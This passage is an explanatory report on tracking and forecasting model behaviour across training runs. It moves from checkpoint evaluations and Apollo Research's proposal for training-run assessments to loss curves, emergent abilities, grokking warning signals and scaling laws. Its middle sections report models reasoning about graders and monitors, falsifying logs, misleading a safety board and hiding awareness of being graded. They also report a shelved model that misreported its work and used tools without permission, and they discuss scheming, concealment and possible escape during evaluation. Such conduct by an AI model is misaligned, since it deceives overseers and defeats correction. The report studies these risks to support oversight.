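Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the success rate on "The Last Ones" rose. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. If the twenty results, nine successes and eleven failures, were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

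"Cooling Tower" adds some evidence. If the first checkpoint also made ten attempts at it and failed them all, shuffling the results within each simulation would give the newer checkpoint nine or more total successes only about 3% of the time. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably better, but these results don't show by how much. The average number of steps completed would distinguish the two more clearly, because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

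Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a gain between checkpoints. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The later version was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Neither AISI nor Epoch AI describes what Anthropic changed between the two versions.

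The early checkpoint and a stronger version were both called Mythos Preview, which confused people. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI points out that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint, which was used for some of the benchmark results, but says that Anthropic gave partner organizations the stronger version on April 7. AISI's April results therefore understated the capabilities of the model those partners already had.

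### Reasoning about graders during training

In March 2026 OpenAI, working with Apollo, published measurements from several checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model it had released in April 2025. The checkpoints cover part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. During this run, o3's remarks about being in an alignment test became ten times as common. OpenAI also tracked a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention grading or monitoring. For example, a model falsifying a log might consider whether another language model will judge how believable the entries are.

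Metagaming increased over the run, on tests of both alignment and capability. In the log test, OpenAI found that the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more. In another test, OpenAI gave the model an incentive to underperform by telling it that a high score on a set of questions would block its release, and its reasoning about evaluations increased over training. There was no such increase when OpenAI said that a low score would block release.

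In one test, the model answers a survey about how much power it wants, then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that can deny it upgrades. Over the training run, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but it misled the board about as often at the end as at the start.

The model's vocabulary also changed. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on but later became common, and they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever was scoring the model. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after extensive manual reading. A keyword search built from an early checkpoint's reasoning would have missed these words.

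OpenAI then compared a checkpoint from late in this stage with the released o3. Safety training came between the two.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
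| Log with values over a permitted limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

A forecast based on the late checkpoint would have been too optimistic about the second test and far too pessimistic about the third. The fall in the third test is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.

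OpenAI saw metagaming increase in more recent training runs too. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, OpenAI saw reasoning about reward increase again when it gave safety-trained models more capabilities training. OpenAI had not studied that result in depth. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe the grader rewards.

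Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on grader awareness that the model does not put into words. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, summarizes figures from the card for Claude Fable 5, published that June. In coding tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting it. Anthropic's researchers could see this only with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In real use the rate was about 3%. These figures compare training with real use and do not show a trend during training, but Apollo Research cites the Fable 5 card, together with OpenAI's work, as evidence that reasoning about graders increases as training continues.

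A model's written remarks about being tested are therefore a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI warns in its system card that the drop may not be good news. Apollo thinks GPT-5.6 may recognize such tests so easily that it no longer needs to write the thought down.

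### GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. She said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

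GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that it wrote better, handled complex jobs alone more skillfully and showed less "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between an agent staying within its limits and persisting when a task gets hard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". None of these reports gives test scores.

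The reports call GPT-6 Astra the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't say whether the newer model continued the same training run, started a new round of post-training from the same pretrained model, or came from a new pretrained model, so this shouldn't be treated as a comparison of two checkpoints. OpenAI has said it hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and build later GPT-6 models from it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. This suggests that OpenAI expects to fix the problem in post-training, though it had not yet found the cause.

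The case does count against extrapolating from one release to the next. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. A prediction that this improvement would continue into GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed within a month.

### Apollo's case for assessing whole training runs

Apollo Research argued in 2026 for training-run assessments, in which outside experts examine the whole of a frontier model's post-training as well as the final model. The main reason is scheming, which Apollo Research defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while concealing them from the developers. A scheming model escapes detection at the end of training only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing flagrant while the developers can still catch it, and its reasoning is too obscure for them to predict what it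 would do in other situations. Apollo Research recommends looking earlier because it considers a model unlikely to meet both conditions from the start.

According to the post, scheming would most likely originate in reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model might pick up a misaligned goal that would lower its reward in some tasks if it pursued the goal openly. If the model tries hiding the goal to protect its score, and this works, training rewards the hiding. The model would probably be clumsy at first and write out some of its reasoning, as models already do about graders.

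A second possibility is that training brings out a broadly misaligned character in the pretrained model. Such a model would have to misbehave openly for a while before it learned what its overseers could see. Scheming might also arise in pretraining. The author thinks this is unlikely but would not expect current methods to detect it.

Further training could then remove the evidence of the goal without removing the goal. Each time developers catch and penalize a misbehavior, the model may learn when not to misbehave and become harder to catch with a staged opportunity. Its written reasoning may also become less revealing. Training often penalizes length, so the model may stop writing out steps it has practiced many times. Training on polite, harmless answers can also change the tone of its private reasoning. And developers who find alarming reasoning may fine-tune the model on nicer-looking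 examples, which after enough rounds is hard to distinguish from training it to hide its thoughts.

The post describes three levels of access.

| Level | What the outside assessor gets | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and raw reasoning from intermediate checkpoints | Catch a tendency while it is still visible |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks, reward models and records of attempts | See whether training rewarded the tendency, and where it came from |
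| Process reviews | A log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded | Judge how hard the developer pushed against visible warning signs |

Checkpoint tests can start immediately, because a developer can run an assessor's tests on its own computers and send back the results. Letting assessors query the checkpoints themselves is more useful, because they can then follow up on what they find. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors may already allow some such access.

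Data inspections expose trade secrets. Apollo says a developer can protect material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them, but that only a confidentiality agreement can protect secrets that fit in a sentence. It suggests starting with an old training run, or with the training data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently.

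Apollo expects process reviews to raise far fewer trade-secret problems than data inspections, since a developer could share a redacted log. But nobody yet knows how much intervention by the developer is too much. For Claude Opus 4, such a log might record that an outside test found worrying behavior, that the developers then found that a dataset was missing, and that they went on to make several other changes. A reviewer could ask which changes addressed the cause and which only suppressed the behavior in the test.

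Apollo also argues for using outsiders because developers have little commercial reason to look for misbehavior that users won't notice, and they can't prove a reassuring claim about their training without revealing private data. An outside group can check the data, publish only the conclusion, and build up expertise across several companies. The assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

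The author is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterward, and estimates a little over a 50% chance that it would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end. The author is more confident that the model's behavior will become less revealing than that its written reasoning will, and thinks the concern would disappear if interpretability tools could detect scheming directly. The author acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in real training.

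OpenAI's results support parts of the argument. In o3, reasoning about graders was visible in the late checkpoint and in one test had almost vanished from the released model. This metagaming isn't the same as scheming, though. OpenAI found no sign that o3 had taken on a misaligned character, and the model's successful reward hacking stayed very low over that part of training. The Fable 5 figures are a problem for Apollo's proposal, because the model rarely wrote down its awareness of graders even in training. The proposal needs only some instances to be legible, but if most aren't, assessors who read the reasoning of intermediate checkpoints may already be too late.

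### When only the deployed model matters

One reply to Apollo is that only the deployed model can harm users, so it doesn't matter how its earlier versions behaved. Apollo accepts this for any property that testers can easily bring out in the final model. If an intermediate checkpoint often used slurs, testers can check directly whether the final model does, and if it doesn't, the earlier behavior is irrelevant. The same is true of the willingness of earlier Claude Opus 4 checkpoints to help sell sham medical products, since Anthropic could give the final model the same prompts.

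The reply mostly holds for capabilities as well. The relevant question for Mythos Preview's partners was what their version could do, whatever an early checkpoint could do, and AISI could test that version. An exception is a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a determined attacker would find, so developers already test versions from before safety training, which are less likely to refuse. Such testing is a limited kind of training-run assessment, and Apollo cites it as a precedent.

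The reply fails when a property is hard to check in the final model but easier to check during training. Apollo's main example is scheming. In the log test, the released o3's rate of 0.7% can mean either honesty or better concealment. Other examples are behaviors that a developer installs on purpose, such as secretly favoring one company or government, or hiding an ability unless the user types a password. Testers of the final model would have to detect a slight bias across thousands of answers or guess the password, but the training data would probably contain the instructions or examples that taught the behavior. In these cases, inspecting the data is more useful than testing checkpoints.

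Some models may also be too dangerous to test at the end of training. A sufficiently capable and misaligned model might escape during the evaluation. If it became misaligned before it became that capable, testing an earlier checkpoint could have revealed the misalignment safely. The reply also leaves out the risk, which METR raised in 2025, that a model does harm inside the company before its public release.

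## Can later behavior be forecast from the early part of the same run?

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each learned how a model had changed by testing the newer checkpoint. A developer with several checkpoints from one run can also try to use them to predict what a later checkpoint will do before it exists. This works best for the loss, which usually falls along a smooth curve, and much less well for particular skills and habits, which are what safety tests measure.

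### Extending the loss curve

In ordinary pretraining, the loss often follows a power law that levels off toward a floor:

$$L(t)=a+b\,t^{-c}$$

Here t is the number of steps, a is the floor, b sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and c sets how fast the gap closes. Three measurements are enough to find the three unknowns. Suppose the loss is 2.15 at step 100, 2.075 at step 400 and 2.0375 at step 1,600. The loss falls by 0.075 over the first quadrupling of steps and by 0.0375 over the second. Under the formula, each drop is 4^c times as large as the next, so 4^c = 2 and c = 0.5. The factor t^(−0.5) falls by 0.05, from 0.1 at step 100 to 0.05 at step 400, so 0.05b = 0.075 and b = 1.5. Then a = 2.15 − 0.15 = 2. For step 6,400, the formula predicts 2 + 1.5/80, or about 2.019.

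Small measurement errors matter more the further ahead the developer forecasts. If the middle measurement had been 2.080, the same calculation would give a c of about 0.36, a floor of about 1.97, and a prediction of 2.012 for step 6,400, only 0.007 away from the original forecast. But at 1.6 million steps, the two forecasts are 2.001 and 1.977, a gap equal to about a year of OpenAI's pretraining progress at its pace before 2026. Real forecasters fit hundreds of points instead of three, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove the problem.

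The formula also assumes that training conditions stay the same. OpenCoder's early loss curves for Python showed no sign of the drops that came after the learning rate and data mix changed late in training. In the division run, a curve fitted to the rising held-out loss would have predicted a further rise, but the loss later fell.

### A task that needs ten correct steps

Even a perfect forecast of the loss may be of little use for predicting a skill, because rare tokens barely affect the average loss and many tasks require a series of correct steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

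| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model must get ten independent steps right to complete a task, raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from 11% to 60%. The same 15-point gain from 50% to 65% raises it only from 0.1% to 1.3%. On a test of 100 problems, a model with 60% accuracy per step would score zero more often than not. A developer who tested checkpoints with 50%, 60%, 80% and 95% accuracy per step might therefore record 0, 0, 11 and 60 successes, and the skill would seem to have appeared suddenly.

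The developer could have predicted this by measuring accuracy per step, extrapolating that curve, and raising the result to the tenth power. The forecast would still be rough, because predicting 96% accuracy per step when the true figure is 93% gives a success rate of 66% instead of 48%. The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful, since a model may notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it and make more.

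### Does the metric create the jump?

Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that large models have, that small ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these sudden gains come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability that an answer of L tokens is exactly right is roughly exp(−loss)^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Counting wrong tokens would instead show steady progress. They wrote about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to one model at different points in its training.

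"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored. It examines the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, the ability appeared suddenly as models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance, so their earlier zeros came partly from tests that were too small. The paper also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, where more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

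The reported jumps appear mostly under two scores, but that doesn't show that all of them would vanish under another. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on checkpoints from the middle of training. It used two multiple-choice tests, C-Eval and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. On each, it compared accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option and with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three began to improve once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. A jump tied to a loss threshold is easier to forecast than one at a random time, because the loss is easier to predict. An improvement that looks sharp when plotted against loss can also be gradual over training time, since the loss falls slowly late in a run.

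Evidence since then has favored a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two separate groups, one with the ability and one without. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion to use continuous internal measurements and still found discontinuous changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the probability of the correct token also rises sharply, both during training and across model sizes, and that the timing of the rise varies randomly between seeds and between training steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, accepts that the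 choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but points to sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behavior reflect a real change in the mechanism.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models hopped between different ways of generalizing as pretraining went on. This happened on the paper's own set of tests, even when the researchers scored the models with probabilities, but the same models were stable on ten common benchmarks. A curve fitted to a few checkpoints can't capture a behavior that switches back and forth, and a developer who looked only at the common benchmarks wouldn't see the switching.

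The dispute matters more for forecasting than for safety. If a smoother score exists, the developer should track it, as AISI does when it counts the completed steps of a simulated attack. But an attacker needs the whole attack to work, so a jump from 11% to 60% is a real increase in danger even if the accuracy per step rose smoothly. The opposite error is to call a sharp curve a change of regime when it is only an artifact of measurement or small samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length treatment of deep learning theory, sensibly advises ruling out such artifacts first.

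### Choosing a recipe before the runs finish

Developers comparing recipes need only the ranking, which might seem easier to predict than the scores. A common method is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016) applied to tuning machine-learning systems. The developer starts many short runs, stops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. With 16 recipes, all 16 run for 1,000 steps, the best 8 continue to 2,000, the best 4 to 4,000, the best 2 to 8,000, and the winner to 16,000. This takes 48,000 steps in total, while training every recipe to the end would take 256,000.

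The saving depends on the early ranking predicting the final ranking well. If a recipe would have ranked first at step 16,000 but ranks ninth at step 1,000, the method drops it in the first round. The developer never finds out, because nobody finishes the stopped runs. Early leads can fade, as one did in Chen and colleagues' BERT experiment. Hyperband, a later version of the method, reduces the risk by repeating the tournament with fewer recipes and longer first rounds, but it uses more compute.

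Early results can be an especially poor guide when they are used to tune the learning rate. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues studied programs that do this automatically by looking a limited number of steps ahead. Even when the programs looked 100 steps ahead, which was typical of such work, they set the learning rate several orders of magnitude too low.

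A model with two parameters shows the reason. Let the loss be ½x² + 0.005y², so that x has a steep slope and y a very shallow one. Suppose x starts at its best value, 0, but each training step also adds random noise to it in proportion to the learning rate η. Suppose y has no noise and starts far away, where it contributes 1 to the loss. If the noise in x has a variance of 1 before the learning rate scales it, the average loss after k steps, once the noise has settled, is

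$$(1-0.01\eta)^{2k}+\frac{\eta}{2(2-\eta)}$$

A high learning rate speeds up the slow progress on y (the first term) but increases the jitter in x (the second term).

| Steps | Loss with η = 0.5 | Loss with η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

After 10 steps, the low learning rate has the lower loss, because the jitter raises the high rate's loss immediately and progress on y has hardly begun. The curves cross at about step 20, and the high rate stays far ahead until they cross again at nearly 1,900 steps. After that, the high rate's remaining loss is all jitter. Choosing a rate from a 10-step trial would therefore give the right final setting for a long run but the wrong one for a run of 1,000 steps. The best plan is to start with the high rate and lower it during training, as developers usually do.

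*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports experiments in which the ranking of two conditions reversed. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favor an animal, such as dogs, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" on the numbers and measured how much more likely it was to name the animal than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The teacher and student started from either the same pretrained model or different ones.

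With Pythia models of 160 million parameters, the effect between copies of the same model peaked between 3,750 and 12,500 steps and had fallen by step 25,000, where the experiments ended. At that point, five of eleven models still had more than 80% of their peak effect, but one had only 11%. The average effect between different models was weaker but still rising, so the size of the same-model advantage depends on when training stops. The ranking was more stable. The same-model student led at every tested step in 70 of the 72 comparisons that kept the teacher and its numbers fixed. In the other two, a student from a different model overtook it between steps 12,500 and 25,000. None of the 15 comparisons with OLMo models, which ran for half as long, showed a reversal.

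So a developer who had stopped early would have picked the better condition in nearly every case but misjudged how much better it was. This was an easy test for the method because the two conditions differed a great deal on average. Recipes that reach the last round of successive halving usually perform similarly, so their ranking is more likely to reverse.

Tang and colleagues also tested the same effect on pretraining checkpoints of these small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same checkpoint, the effect was weak for much of pretraining and then increased sharply, at a time that varied from model to model. The teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly even at the early checkpoints, so testing that preference would not have predicted the increase. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, the effect was present by step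 4,000 of 143,000, with no later jump. This training method differed in other ways too, so it isn't clear which difference explains the change in timing.

### Predicting which passages a model will memorize

A more specific forecast is which passages a model will memorize. Developers don't want a finished model to recite private data or copyrighted text, so it would help to know early which passages are at risk. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if a model given 32 tokens of it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They tested whether smaller Pythia models, or early checkpoints of the largest one, could identify the passages that the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorize.

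The precision of such a prediction is the share of flagged passages that the final model memorizes, and its recall is the share of the passages memorized by the final model that the early model flagged. If the final model memorizes 1,000 passages and the early model flags 210, 200 of them correctly, precision is 95% and recall is 20%. Biderman and colleagues found similar values for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters. Recall rose with the size of the predicting model, to roughly 80% for the model with 6.9 billion parameters, though that model's precision was somewhat lower.

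For this purpose, recall matters more than precision. If an early or small model reproduces a patient's record, the developer can be fairly sure that the large model will too, but if it doesn't, the developer has learned little. Biderman and colleagues found that a partly trained checkpoint of the large model was a better guide than a finished smaller model. But an early checkpoint can't have memorized text it hasn't been trained on yet, so it can't be used to predict memorization of passages that come later in the training data.

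### Fine-tuning today's model to predict a later one

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2024) tried to predict when a model will be able to do a task from only a few examples in its prompt. They started from the premise that fine-tuning on a task lets a weaker model do it. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fine-tuned on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend toward almost none to estimate how strong a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning.

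This could be combined with a forecast of the loss, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a model can do the task once its loss falls to 2.10 if it is fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, to 2.07 with 100 examples, and to 2.04 with 10. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the threshold by 0.03, so with one example, which stands in here for no fine-tuning, the threshold would be about 2.01. The loss curve fitted earlier, 2 + 1.5/√t, reaches 2.01 at step 22,500. If the real threshold were 2.005, the model would gain the ability at step 90,000, and if it were 1.99, the model would never gain it, because the fitted loss stays above 2. When the threshold is this close to 2, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted timing.

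Snell and colleagues tested their method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school math problems of GSM8K. Using only small models, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability being tested. They chose benchmarks on which larger open models were already known to succeed, and held those models back to check the predictions. The method also needs a named task and solved examples, so a developer could use it to forecast dangerous skills that evaluators have already listed, but not to discover new ones.

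### Warning signs of a sudden change

A sudden change may also leave traces before it happens. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), by Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, reports that the loss of runs that grokked much later oscillated in a characteristic way during the first few passes through the training data. The researchers detected the oscillations with a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve down into regular waves and measures the strength of each. They attribute the oscillations to the model escaping from steep walls that surround certain solutions. The method predicts whether a run will grok, but not when.

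Several methods from 2026 monitor a run during training. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) tests whether the order of two training updates matters. Xu updates one copy of the model on batch A and then batch B, updates another copy on B and then A, and measures how far apart the two sets of parameters end up, relative to the sizes of the two updates. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference. A growing gap means that the slope changes quickly from place to place. Xu says the signal begins when the gap exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum.

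The signal came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested parentheses. On SCAN, a benchmark that turns simple commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, it came first in the 11 runs that grokked and had a detectable signal. Training with perturbations that enlarged the gap also sped up grokking on both tasks, which suggests that the signal is connected to the cause. But Xu measured the lead times after the runs had ended. On SCAN, the lead times fit the formula 0.149·T^1.18, where T is the step at which the model grokked, so a developer can't use it to predict grokking without already knowing T. The formula also can't hold for slow runs, because at any T above about 39,000 it puts the signal before the start of training. Xu's slowest run grokked at about step 115,000.

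A warning signal is also of little use if it goes off in runs where nothing happens. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported on such false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities that a network assigned to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a linear model to how those probabilities changed from step to step. An alarm went off when the linear model fitted badly for two windows in a row.

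Wang and colleagues fixed the rule in advance and tried it on 17 runs with new random seeds, 5 of which grokked. The alarm caught 4 of the 5, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also went off in 6 of the 12 runs that didn't grok. A more sensitive setting caught all 5 but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12, while a stricter one caught 2 and raised false alarms in 3. On another group of seeds, the original rule raised almost no alarms and missed every jump. They describe the signal as a way to pick out periods worth a closer look, which is about as much as these results support.

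*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most thorough test, though it was done by a single researcher with one graphics card. Howe objects that earlier work on warning signals never scored them as forecasts. He thinks a proper test needs runs that the method hasn't seen, a stated margin of error, and runs in which the ability can't appear, to count false alarms. He tried to forecast when models form induction heads, which copy from earlier text. Before they form, a head in the first layer usually learns to attend to the previous token, and Howe used that as the warning.

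He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the runs gave it nearly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ordered the runs just as well, but gave only 50 steps of notice. Rank correlation therefore doesn't distinguish a rule that forecasts the jump from one that detects it as it happens.

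Howe then fixed his rule, recorded it publicly, and tested it on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. To try to break the rule, he built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that had no way to learn induction. The warning was a false alarm in all ten. He replaced it with one that requires two signs at the same time, the previous-token head and a first slight improvement in the model's copying, and this produced no false alarms in either language.

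The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. The proportion stayed roughly constant, with the warning coming about 84% of the way to the ability across 80 runs. Howe used this to make a new rule, which puts the arrival between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning. A warning at step 5,000 would mean an arrival between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule held in all 5 runs at a learning rate he hadn't used before. The interval isn't much narrower than the whole spread of arrival times in the first 30 runs, so the rule is useful because it still works when the settings change.

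Public models show the same order of events. In Pythia, the previous-token head had formed at about 1 billion tokens, when induction was still missing. Induction appeared by about 2 billion tokens in all five models that Howe checked. He found that the previous-token head also came first in two generations of OLMo models. He can't use these models to test his forecasts of individual runs, because each developer published only one run per recipe.

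Forecasting worked less well in the grokking experiments. Howe used 466 earlier runs, and in one setting a combined signal gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice. But the thresholds he had fitted on one task didn't transfer to another, and the signal with the fewest false alarms failed when he changed the training method. In another set of runs, some networks that never generalized showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before they generalized. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but a planned repeat showed that it mostly reflected which runs he had altered. Li and colleagues' measure of expert routes in OLMoE hasn't undergone any such test.

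Howe's work covers one ability in very small models, and he registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party. He says the work doesn't yet apply to frontier models, because most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor and a frontier developer usually has only one run of its kind.

### What developers could have known in advance

Loss is the easiest thing to forecast, as long as the developer doesn't change the training recipe. For a known task with many steps, accuracy on each step gives some warning of success on the whole task. Fine-tuning can suggest whether an ability is close to appearing. A small or early model can be used to identify some of the passages that a large one will recite, though it will miss many. For a few well-understood mechanisms, researchers have predicted when each would form in runs they hadn't seen.

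In all of these cases, researchers had identified the behavior beforehand and could measure it in earlier runs. By contrast, they recognized only in hindsight that o3 had used new words for its graders and that longer pretraining had harmed OLMo-1B's fine-tuning. Reward hacking is in between, because developers know what to look for but not when it will start. Deng and colleagues found that the timing varies a lot even between runs of the same recipe.

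Reward hacking may also be the behavior for which Howe's method is easiest to copy. A developer can train the same model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, so that hacking earns no reward. Any warning sign that also appears in those runs is a false alarm, and the developer would learn this before relying on the sign in the main run.

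## How well does a smaller run predict the full one?

Howe could score his forecasts because he trained dozens of models from start to finish. A frontier developer usually gets only one full run but can do many small ones, and the most reliable forecasts come from a series of small runs of increasing size. These forecasts work well for the loss and fairly well for some test scores, but almost nothing is known about whether they work for a model's alignment.

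### A ladder of small runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's results to the resources that went into it. For the loss, the usual form is

$$L(C)=a\,C^{b}+c$$

Here C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This curve has the same shape as the loss curve within one run, with a negative exponent b and a floor c, but each point is the final loss of a separate run.

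Suppose a developer trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their final losses are 3.0, 2.6, 2.28 and 2.024. The drops are 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, each 80% of the one before. If the pattern holds for the four more tenfold steps needed to reach the full run, the loss falls by another 0.60, to 1.42. The four smaller runs together use about 0.01% of the full run's compute.

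### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example. OpenAI fitted a formula relating loss to training compute to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any of its partial results, the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code kept out of the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because the report leaves out the model's size and the amount of compute.

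OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, the set of programming problems. For a group of problems P, it fitted

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P[\log \text{pass rate}(C)]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

The left side is zero when a model solves every problem on every try, and it grows as the model fails more often. Suppose it is 4.0, 2.8 and 1.96 for models trained with a hundred-thousandth, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the final compute. These values correspond to typical pass rates of 1.8%, 6.1% and 14%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.7. If that pattern holds over the remaining thousandfold increase, the left side will be 0.67 for the full run, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 51%.

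OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

The method works only for problems that every model in the ladder solves at least once in many attempts. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so the curve can't be fitted. This is a serious limit for safety, since the skills that worry evaluators most are often ones no small model has shown.

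### A trend that reversed

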